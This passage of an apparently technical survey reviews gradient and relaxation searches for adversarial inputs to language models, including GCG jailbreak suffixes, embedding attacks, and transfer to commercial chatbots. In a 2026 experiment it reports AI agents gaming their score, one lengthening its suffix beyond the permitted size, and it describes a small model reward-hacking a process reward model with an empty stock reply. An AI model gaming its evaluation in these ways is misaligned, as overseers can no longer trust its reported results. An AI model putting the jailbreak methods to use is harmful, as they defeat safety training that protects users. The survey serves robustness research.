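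With these prompts, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. For BERT, an older model, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best prompt for RoBERTa contained five words with no obvious connection, including "atmosphere" and "Clone", which a person trying out sensible phrases would be unlikely to find.

### Searching through mixtures of tokens

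A continuous relaxation replaces each token with a mixture of tokens, such as 60% A and 40% C, and gives the model the weighted average of their embeddings. The mixture weights are real numbers, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient descent and adjust every position at once. The attacker then has to convert the mixtures back to actual tokens.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, a method that treats the weights as probabilities for drawing a text at random. GBDA stores a score for every vocabulary token at each position. At every step it adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and applies the softmax. The mixture is even at high temperatures and becomes almost a single token as the temperature nears zero, with each token getting the largest weight as often as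 the original scores imply. The model therefore processes mixtures that resemble the texts GBDA will later draw, and the attacker can still compute a gradient.

GBDA also adds two penalties to the loss, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for changes to the original meaning. After the search, it samples actual texts and tests them on the classifier. Some fail even when the optimised loss is low, because a mixture only approximates a text, so GBDA keeps sampling until one succeeds or it reaches a limit.

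Guo and colleagues wanted to know why attacks on text were weaker than attacks on images, which could reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero on almost any task. On news articles, their gradient-based attack, GBDA, cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5%, while BERT-Attack, an earlier word-substitution attack, cut it to 10.6%. They conclude that gradient search can make attacks on text as effective as attacks on images. GBDA came close for this classifier, but BERT-Attack had only black-box access, so the comparison doesn't show whether a relaxation works better than ranking token swaps.

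*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, a method that stays closer to real text. PEZ keeps a vector that can take any value for each position, but never feeds these vectors to the model. At each step, it finds the token nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses that gradient to update the vectors. At the end, it outputs the nearest tokens.

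The four-token example shows why the moving vector helps. With a step size of 0.1, one step from A leads to 0.24, which is still nearest to A. A method that rounded after every step would return to 0 each time. PEZ keeps the 0.24 and adds to it, so after three steps the vector is at 0.72 and the nearest token is B. PEZ does not settle at B, because the slope there still points gently upwards. The vector drifts on until C is nearest, then jumps back. The nearest token is B at most steps and occasionally C.

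Wen and colleagues built PEZ mainly to find prompts for image generators. Given a picture, it searched for eight tokens that would make a generator produce a similar one. On one large set of web images, the generated pictures scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals. Another tool, which wrote prompts of about 77 tokens using a captioning program and a large bank of ready-made phrases, scored 0.707.

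### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, went back to ranking swaps and applied it to chatbots. Their greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search looks for a suffix, a string of tokens to add after the user's request. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with a chosen target of H tokens:

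loss = −log p(t₁ | prompt) − log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | prompt, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

A harmless target might be "The capital of France is Rome". For a jailbreak, the target is the start of a response that agrees to the request and repeats it. Zou and colleagues explain that the repetition matters because a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke could also make the model begin with "Sure".

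The search starts from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens. With the settings of Zou and colleagues, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors of all 20 suffix tokens.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose slopes promise the largest fall in the loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and compute the exact loss for each.
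4. Make the one swap with the lowest loss, then start again from the new suffix.

Over 500 steps, this requires 500 × 512 = 256,000 exact evaluations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every possible single-token swap at each step would take about 1,250 times as many. GCG changes only one token per step, so it doesn't depend on several promising swaps also working together. It always makes the best swap in its sample, even when that swap raises the loss, because it compares the candidates only with each other.

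At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and evaluates swaps only there, whereas GCG spreads its evaluations over every position. If only a few positions offer a useful swap, AutoPrompt will often choose one that doesn't.

### What the searches found in 2023

Zou and colleagues compared the methods on two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their hardest test was to make a model output an exact harmful string when the user message contained only the 20 optimised tokens. The strings averaged 16 tokens. The table gives the success rate over 100 strings.

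| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |

The comparison between GCG and AutoPrompt is fair because both had 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. PEZ and GBDA also had 500 steps, but they ran 16 attempts in parallel, each with only one forward and one backward pass per step. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, as it usually does, GCG used roughly ten times as much computation as either of them.

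GCG found working messages of the same length for most of the strings on the same two models, so PEZ and GBDA scored zero because their searches failed, whatever the exact reason, and not because the models were unable to produce the strings. A tester who had used only PEZ and GBDA would have found no working messages in 400 attempts and might have concluded that the models could not produce these strings.

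GCG also missed attacks that probably existed. In an easier test, any reply that made a reasonable attempt at a harmful request counted as a success. When Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests, GCG succeeded on 56% of them with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests at once, adding a request whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. Both sets of requests come from the same collection, so suitable suffixes very likely existed for many of the requests where the separate searches failed. The search over 25 requests used more computation, which may explain part of the difference. On Vicuna-7B, both methods succeeded at least 98% of the time.

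The paper dates from July 2023 and its white-box tests used small models, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial models that the search had never used. More than 30 later methods build on GCG.

The experiment doesn't show how much of GCG's success comes from the gradient, because it had no version that drew its candidates at random. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) included one in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. They generated pictures from 100 prompts that people had written for an image generator, then tried to recover suitable prompts from the pictures. GCG, PEZ and random search each had 3,000 steps to raise a score for how well the prompt matched the picture. Like GCG, the random search tested a batch of 512 single-token swaps at each step and kept the best, but it chose the swaps without a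 gradient.

GCG and random search performed similarly. Both came close to their best prompts within about 25 steps and then improved very slowly. PEZ was slower at first, but its prompts led to pictures more like the originals, even though GCG scored slightly higher on the objective they were all optimising. Captions from a captioning program, which did no search, also led to pictures closer to the originals than GCG's were. So part of GCG's gain on the objective did not make its pictures more like the originals.

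Williams and colleagues raise but don't answer the questions of why the gradient made so little difference and why PEZ, which Zou and colleagues had found ineffective for jailbreaking, beat GCG here. The gradient may have made little difference because many different words describe a picture about equally well, so 512 random swaps nearly always include a good one. When the model has to output one exact string, far fewer of the possible swaps may help, which would make a shortlist chosen using the gradient more useful.

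### Relaxed descent made to work

GCG's weakness is how much compute it needs. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) note that attacks of this kind typically need more than 100,000 runs of the model. They returned to relaxation and adapted PGD to it. Each position of the suffix holds one weight per vocabulary token, and the weights must be at least 0 and add up to 1. After every gradient step, the method projects the weights back onto the set that meets these constraints. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the rest add up to 1. Small weights disappear, so in one of their runs only about 10 of some 65,000 tokens typically remained possible at each position after the projections.

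In the four-token example, the search starts with all the weight on A. The slopes for the four weights are 0, −2.4, −7.2 and 2.4, so a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to 1, 0.24, 0.72 and −0.24. Subtracting 0.36 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves 64% A and 36% C. The average embedding is then 1.08, and the loss falls from 1.44 to 0.014. But A still has the largest weight, so rounding selects A and returns the loss to 1.44. Further steps approach 60% A and 40% C, where the loss is zero before rounding, but rounding still gives A.

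Geisler and colleagues therefore limit how evenly the weights are spread. They use the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. It is 0 for a single token and 0.48 for the mixture of 60% A and 40% C. With a limit of 0.2, the only mixtures with zero loss are mostly B, such as 90% B and 10% C, although the search still has to reach one of them. After each step, the method takes the token with the largest weight at every position, computes the exact loss of the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far. If it makes no progress for a while, it restarts from the best text.

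On Vicuna, the relaxed search succeeded on 87% of requests after 60 seconds, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. It ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG ran 0.3, but each of its steps achieves less than one of GCG's. Geisler and colleagues estimate that it reaches the same results up to ten times faster overall. They ran 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them, so the speedup would be smaller for someone attacking a single request. They also judged success by matching patterns in the reply, which is a cruder test than having people read it.

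The limit on mixing may matter less than the toy example suggests. The average loss was 0.078 with both the limit and an option to vary the suffix length, and 0.092 with neither, but the uncertainty in these figures is about as large as the difference. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. Their method adjusts the weights directly and projects them, whereas GBDA passes noisy scores through a softmax.

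GBDA's success rate also differed between the two papers. Zou and colleagues reported 4% on individual requests to Vicuna, a tenth of what Geisler and colleagues found. Geisler and colleagues had tried 256 combinations of settings for GBDA, but they also tested success differently, so it is hard to say how much the tuning contributed. Still, the 4% was a poor estimate of how well relaxations could work.

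### Search algorithms designed by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents designed the search algorithms. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic that can write and run code. It had the code and results of 33 earlier attacks, including GCG and many of its descendants. In each round it read the results so far, wrote a new algorithm, submitted it to a computing cluster and checked its score. The agent did not write any attack text.

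In the central test, the algorithm had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The test used no harmful material, and because random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, the score reflects only how well it searches. Each run was limited to 10^17 arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of two operations per weight and token, that is enough for nearly 300,000 evaluations of a model with 7 billion weights, slightly more than GCG used in 2023.

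The agent ran 100 experiments across three open models in turn, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, moving to the next when progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers tuned each of the 25 best earlier methods with 100 trials of Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. Three other agents attempted the same task. The table gives average losses on Qwen-2.5-7B, where lower is better. Only the targets in the last column were new to the algorithms.

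| Search algorithm | Targets used in development | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Same method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best by GPT-5.5, without a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

Claude's best algorithm reached about a tenth of the loss of the best tuned earlier method. *Claudini* also gives the tuned loss on the development targets as 1.41, which would still be more than ten times the loss of Claude's algorithm. Tuning alone had cut the earlier method's loss on new targets by more than a third, so a comparison with untuned methods would have exaggerated the value of the new designs.

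The winning algorithm is a relaxation. It combines two versions of an existing method, which moves gradually from broad mixtures of tokens to single tokens, with a known trick for rescaling gradients inside the model. Claude then tried 46 variations that changed only the settings. Most of the progress came from such recombination and tuning, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. The more original ideas were ways to free a stuck search, such as replacing some tokens at random after a long stretch without improvement.

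The agents depended heavily on the earlier research. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the development targets was 2.12 instead of 0.12. GPT-5.5's was 6.03 instead of 1.06.

The agent-designed search algorithms also did well outside the random-token test. They succeeded on up to 80% of harmful queries against a safety classifier, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. They also succeeded on all attempts against a large model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method.

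The agents sometimes raised their scores without improving the search method. In one run, after about 95 attempts, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted size, trying many random seeds, and starting each search from the previous best suffix. The score on the development target improved, but the gains did not carry over to new targets.

Within its first eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a more instructive shortcut, which was to start the search with the target already in the input. This is possible because the attacker has 15 tokens and the target has only 10. The model then only has to repeat part of its input. The shortcut gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest in the table. The researchers left it out of the main comparison because they wanted better search algorithms, but it shows that inputs with very low loss existed for these targets. The best tuned earlier method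 mostly failed to find them, with an average loss of 2.45.

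## Controlled comparisons of continuous and discrete inputs

When a search for harmful text finds nothing, either the model has no such weakness or the search missed it. In June 2023, when known text attacks mostly failed against chat models, Carlini and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

They first ran an ordinary attack experiment with two search methods, GBDA (the mixture method described earlier) and ARCA (a 2023 method that generalises HotFlip). The attacker could write 30 tokens of a conversation and succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. When the attack tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time and GBDA 16% on GPT-2, an early language model with no safety training. The rates were 61% and 10% on a LLaMA model trained only to chat, and 8% and 1%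 on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic replies.

The drop from 61% to 8% might mean that safety training removed most of the harmful behaviour, or that it made successful inputs rarer and ARCA was bad at finding rare inputs. ARCA's success on the same LLaMA model fell from 61% to 2% when the attack tokens came before the question instead of after it, which favours the second explanation.

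### Tests with a known solution

To measure the searches separately from the models, Carlini and colleagues built test problems whose solutions they had already found by brute force. They took short openings from Wikipedia, put many different strings in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama". But if the text in front is "The first name [", GPT-2 will probably close the bracket. The search is then tested on whether it can find a string that makes GPT-2 follow "Barack" with a closing bracket.

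The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test. When there were too many possible strings to try, the researchers sampled a million. They kept openings that usually led to the same token but occasionally to another, and chose the least likely token as the target. About one string in a million produced it.

Every test had a solution, so any failure was a failure of the search. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%.

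These results are poor even compared with random guessing. If one string in a million works, a million random guesses will include a working string 63% of the time, although that many guesses may take far more computation than ARCA used. Working strings can also be numerous even when they are rare. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one in a million of its possible 20-token strings is still around 10^88 strings.

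The tests prove that the searches were weak, but not that any prompt could have made Vicuna give a toxic reply. They used GPT-2 and harmless targets because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. They also contain only problems that brute force could solve, so a search could pass them all and still miss a failure that occurs for one string in a trillion.

Later searches are much stronger, but GPT-5.5's shortcut in the 2026 experiment with agent-designed algorithms showed that they too can miss solutions that exist.

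### Text and images as inputs to similar models

Carlini and colleagues then attacked three open chat models that accept pictures. Two, Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, pass image features to Vicuna, the model on which token attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time. The third, LLaMA Adapter, uses a related language model. The attack started from a picture of random noise and ran PGD for at most 500 steps to make the model more likely to begin its reply with chosen toxic text. It succeeded every time on all three models.

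The table shows how far the successful pictures were from their starting points. The last column gives the change that would produce the same L2 distance if applied equally to every value. This conversion assumes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so it is only a rough guide.

| Model | Mean L2 distance | Equivalent change per value, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 3.91 | 2.6 |
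| Mini GPT-4, RLHF version | 2.71 | 1.8 |
| Mini GPT-4, instruction-tuned version | 2.51 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA | 0.86 | 0.6 |

Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these averages differ by a factor of only 3 to 4.5.

The gap between 8% and 100% cannot be attributed entirely to continuous inputs, because the two experiments differed in other ways. Vicuna's safety training used text. The layers that connect images to Vicuna were trained mainly on captioned images, and nobody had trained the combined system to refuse harmful requests that arrived as images. The image attack may therefore have bypassed safety training that a text attack would have had to overcome. The image attacker also had around 150,000 numbers to adjust, compared with 30 tokens for the text attacker.

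The image attack had no effective perturbation budget either. This probably matters less, since the changes were small anyway. But the starting images were random noise, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed on an ordinary photograph with a budget of, say, 2/255.

The experiment shows that some embeddings make these language models produce toxic text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured from this and the GPT-2 results that a better text search might be able to make an aligned model produce harmful output. Neither piece of evidence proves this, because an adversarial picture's embeddings may be unlike those of any real text, and the existence of rare solutions in GPT-2 doesn't guarantee them in Vicuna.

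As worded, the conjecture was borne out within weeks, when GCG appeared in July 2023 and made both Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-Chat produce harmful text in most tests. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) presents GCG as the improved attack the conjecture had anticipated.

Carlini and colleagues also suggested that text attacks might eventually give the same level of control as image attacks, but the results have been mixed. GCG used far more computation than the image attack and still failed on many target strings with Llama-2. Even the agent-designed searches of 2026 did not always succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests many defences with several kinds of attack, but uses GCG against only one. It calls gradient attacks on text brittle because of the conversion to tokens.

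### Changing the embeddings directly

A cleaner comparison would keep the model and the requests the same and vary only whether the attacker has to use real tokens. The embedding attack in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* comes close. Schwinn and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had used for GCG. They adjusted the embeddings at all attacked positions at once, with no limit on the size of the change.

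The model gave the target opening for every request, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. GCG had succeeded on 56% of individual requests to this model, using thousands of times as many evaluations. The two success rates don't measure quite the same thing, because a reply can begin with the target opening and then fail to answer the request. Schwinn and colleagues saw some replies that kept repeating the same malicious phrase. But the difference in scoring can't explain such a large difference in the number of evaluations.

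This comparison removes some of the confounds in the image experiment, because it involves no vision encoder and the attack enters the model at the same positions as text. The embedding attacker still has more freedom, since each position holds thousands of adjustable numbers. Safety training has also covered only embeddings of real tokens.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to more open models in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They left the request unchanged and added one or more free embeddings after it. To optimize these embeddings, they repeatedly applied the fast gradient sign method without clipping, reversing its direction to lower the loss for a chosen reply.

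The attack succeeded on 100% of requests to every model, except for 99.4% on Vicuna with a single added embedding. A request counted as a success if any reply collected during the search contained no refusal phrase. If the researchers counted only the reply produced when the model first gave the target opening, the rate on Llama-2 could be as low as 68.5%. Searching for longer did not always help, and attacks from the last step often did worse than earlier ones, perhaps because the embedding becomes too specialised in producing the opening.

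Schwinn and colleagues also used embedding attacks to look for knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. One of the models they attacked was a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The attack pushed the model to begin answering a question, but the target text did not include the answer. It recovered more of the forgotten facts than direct questions did, so a model can fail to answer when asked and still contain the information. The result doesn't show whether a user who can only type could extract that information.

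### What is lost in rounding

The simplest way to turn an embedding attack into text is to replace each embedding with the nearest token. This often destroys the attack.

If the attacker has changed the embeddings only slightly, rounding them to the nearest tokens restores the original text. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a jailbreak that changes the embeddings of an existing prompt so little that its visible text stays the same. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) also found that a small change could strongly affect a model's internal representation while the nearest token at each position stayed the same.

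Larger changes face a different problem because tokens are very sparse in embedding space. Suppose a model has 128,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two tokens are then typically about 1.81 apart, and a random point at a similar distance from the origin is about 1.75 from its nearest token. Choosing the nearest token is thus hardly better than choosing one at random. Real embeddings cluster, so choosing the nearest token works somewhat better for them than in this example.

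In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They looked for a single embedding that, placed before any maths problem, makes the model likely to write "Wait" or "But" at the end of each step, so that it never reaches an answer. On 50 school-level problems, R1-Llama, an open model with 8 billion weights, reached the limit of 4,000 tokens every time under attack and 2% of the time without it.

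When the researchers rounded the embedding to the nearest token, the loss returned to about its value before the search. They ran three tests to find out why.

One test took two working embeddings, found from different random starts, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss was low near both ends, so a working embedding can be moved some distance and still work. Rounding each point to its nearest token made the loss high along the whole line, including at the two ends.

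Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the embedding at every step of the search, to find a solution that would better tolerate rounding. The search still converged with noise of 0.2 per number, about ten times the spread of the model's own embedding values, but the result failed after rounding. They conclude that the rounding error is larger than the embedding can tolerate. The search may have made the embedding larger, which would reduce the relative effect of the noise but take the embedding further from every token. Rounding error may also do more harm than random noise of the same size, as adversarial changes did to the classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy digits.

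The third test rounded the embedding to a token every 300 steps and continued the search from there. The loss jumped at each rounding and then recovered, but the jumps did not get smaller over time. Measuring distance in other ways or searching with ten embeddings instead of one made no real difference.

All of these tests start from a continuous solution and round it to tokens, and none searches the tokens directly. They therefore explain why rounding fails, but not whether some ordinary text would also trap the model. For a single token, anyone with the weights could settle this by trying every token in the vocabulary.

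Zhang and colleagues avoided rounding by overwriting the embedding of one token in the model, "!!!!!", with the attack embedding. Typing that token then trapped each of the four reasoning models they tested on every problem, again with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The attack therefore worked through text once the vocabulary contained the right embedding.

### Better rounding through a different search

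The amount lost in rounding also depends on how the attacker searches. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, add a penalty to the loss for each embedding e:

λ · ‖e − average token embedding‖²

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most tokens lie close to the average, so the penalty keeps the search where a real token is more likely to be nearby.

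They compared this method with GCG and with the embedding attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*. They rounded the results of this method and the embedding attack to the nearest tokens. Each method had 250 steps on each of 200 harmful requests per model. An attack counted as a success only if one language model judged the reply harmful and another gave it a high harm score.

| Model | Embedding attack, rounded | With penalty, rounded | GCG |
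|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 31.5% | 10% |
| Falcon-7B | 13% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14% | 48% | 21% |
| MPT-7B | 17% | 42% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5% | 60.5% | 45% |

The first column shows how much the embedding attack depends on not having to produce text. On Llama-2, an attack that had a cumulative success rate of 100% when given as embeddings succeeded on only 5% of requests when given as tokens. Part of that drop comes from this comparison's stricter scoring. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the attack, because a permissive model might have answered a few of the requests without a suffix, and the comparison doesn't test this.

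The penalty explains only part of the improvement. Without it, Chacko and colleagues' method still succeeded on 26.5% of requests to Llama-2 and 17.5% of requests to Vicuna. Most of the gain on Llama-2 therefore came from other changes to the search, including a different optimiser and a cap on gradient size, while most of the gain on Vicuna came from the penalty.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) found that PEZ did poorly at jailbreaking, as Zou and colleagues had found earlier. PEZ keeps its search close to real tokens throughout, but this doesn't guarantee that it will find useful ones.

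### Images converted to tokens inside the model

Some newer models convert pictures into tokens, much as they do with text. An encoder first turns the picture into a list of embeddings. A quantiser then replaces each embedding with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the rest of the model receives only those entries. This rounding might protect the model in the same way that it hinders embedding attacks on text.

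Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found that discrete tokenizers gave very little protection in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. They attacked UniTok, a tokenizer whose output can also be used to classify images. With a budget of 2/255, the attack reduced UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 67.3% to 0%. Accuracy on two easier collections also fell to 0%, from 99.2% and 85.7%. The average accuracy of FuseLIP, a model that combines pictures and text and uses a different tokenizer, fell from 77.3% to 4.0% across four tasks. A chat model built on UniTok answered 66.9% of questions about pictures correctly before the attack and 10.0% after it.

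The quantiser makes gradient attacks difficult because a tiny change to an embedding usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which runs the forward pass normally but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step had left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact but accurate enough to guide the attack.

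Bhagwatkar and colleagues also designed an attack that needs no labels or access to the rest of the model. It changes the pixels to move the embeddings as far as possible from their original positions before the quantiser rounds them. On classification, this often did nearly as much damage as an attack on the complete system, though it was less effective at the smallest budgets.

When this attack failed to fool FuseLIP, it had still changed an average of 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens. Many different token sequences evidently lead to the same answer.

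The image attacker has an easier search than the text attacker, even though the text attacker can write any token sequence and the image attacker can reach only those that small pixel changes produce. The search is easier because the image attacker adjusts pixels, which come before the rounding to tokens, and every permitted picture is a valid input whatever tokens it leads to. The encoder probably helps too. Developers train it together with the codebook, so its embeddings should already lie fairly close to codebook entries, whereas nothing draws an adversarial text embedding towards a real token.

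These experiments mostly measure how often small changes to a picture cause wrong answers about it, so they give little evidence of how often such an attack would jailbreak a chat model. In one worrying example, however, a small change to a picture of a tennis player made the model produce the caption "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." Adversarial training of the tokenizer helped a good deal. One version averaged 65.1% accuracy on the three classification datasets under attack at 2/255, compared with 0% for the original, though its accuracy on unmodified pictures fell from 84.1% to 77.8%.

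### A token search on three reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, usually to a maths problem. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or to train another model. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) looked for tokens that would make such a model give flawed solutions a high score.

They searched for up to 100 tokens using a relaxation similar to GBDA, with a penalty that grew during the search to push each mixture of tokens towards a single token. They developed the tokens on eight solutions to problems from one year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested them on eight from the following year. Scores run from 0 to 1.

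| Reward model | Average score without added tokens | Average score with 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The result for Skywork-1.5B is strong evidence of a weakness because the same tokens tripled the score on problems that the search had not used. The tokens included ordinary connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which suggests that the model gives higher scores to text that merely sounds like mathematical reasoning.

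The other two results are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues say that Skywork-7B's size gives it some protection and that Qwen-7B resists the attack entirely. But they used one random seed and one search method, and similar methods have missed known solutions before. The search also seems to have been weak. On the solutions used in development, Skywork-7B scored 0.352 with 50 tokens and 0.346 with 100, although an attacker should do at least about as well with 100. Qwen-7B's score on its development solutions fell from 0.658 to 0.437, so the search could not even find tokens that avoided lowering the score. They reported their separate attack with a free embedding only for Skywork-1.5B, so there is no continuous result to compare with the two failures.

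In another experiment in the same paper, Tiwari and colleagues found the weakness in Qwen-7B that the token search had missed. They trained a small language model to write solutions that Qwen-7B would score highly. Within 100 training steps, the small model was getting a perfect score of 1.0 and solving none of the problems. It had learned to reply to everything with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and so no mistakes.

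The failed token search would therefore have been a bad reason to trust Qwen-7B. But the language model could write the entire solution, while the token search could only insert text before a flawed one. Qwen-7B's score for a solution is that of its lowest-scoring step, so the inserted tokens could succeed only by raising the scores of the faulty steps, and there may be no sequence of 100 tokens that does this. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a language model against Skywork-7B, so Skywork-7B's low score under attack could still reflect either a robust model or a poor search.

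## Why some attacks transfer between models

An attack transfers if it was found on one model and works on another. A tester whose direct search has failed, as it did on Skywork-7B, can also try attacks that worked on other models. Attackers who have no access to a commercial model's weights do the same, running a white-box search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one.

Transfer also gives evidence about what causes a weakness. An attack that exploits an accident in one model's weights should fail on a model with different weights, while one that exploits a pattern many models learn from similar data may work on several. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found a single, barely visible perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel most photographs, and it also worked well on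 other networks. We would expect this if the theory of non-robust features is correct.

The inference is weaker for text. A request to begin the reply with "Sure" may work on ten chat models simply because all ten follow instructions.

### GCG suffixes on commercial models

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to build three suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones. They found two by searching on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and the third by searching on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. The table gives success rates over 388 harmful requests.

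| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
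| Success with any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row favors the attacker because each request gets up to four attempts. PaLM-2 also produced eight replies per attempt, and one harmful reply was enough to count as a success. The paper's prose gives different figures for two of the models. In one place it reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and in another it reports up to 84% for both. All of these models are long out of date.

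The second row serves as a control. Openly asking for a reply that starts with "Sure, here's" had little effect on the GPT models and none on the others, so that request alone does not explain the suffixes' effect. The suffixes also worked on models that split text into different tokens from Vicuna's, so a shared vocabulary cannot explain the transfer. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the longer input and requested clarification.

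Longer searches did not always improve transfer. In the search on four models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the run, while the loss fell steeply. In the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer declined. Zou and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, in which later token swaps fit the suffix to details of the source models that other models don't share. The loss on one model is therefore a poor guide to how well a suffix will work on another.

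### The distillation hypothesis

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Vicuna's developers trained it on replies from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues point out that, in image research, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. They suggest that the high rate on GPT-3.5 may have the same cause. If so, the 2.1% on Claude 2 need not mean that Claude 2 was more robust. It may just have been less closely related to the source models. (They also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface stopped some of the prompts.)

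The results table from Zou and colleagues only modestly supports this hypothesis. The better Vicuna suffix worked equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After subtracting the requests that each model answered without any suffix, the gain was slightly larger on GPT-3.5, the model that Vicuna imitates (32.5 points), than on GPT-4 (26.5 points). Suffixes built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of closed models. But the hypothesis predicts that these suffixes should work especially well on Claude, and an average over several models can't show whether they did.

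Zou and colleagues proposed a better test, distilling other models on purpose to see whether transfer improves. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) did this with open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. To measure how similarly two models represent text, they first gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations in each model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models divided by the number that appear in either. If the two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

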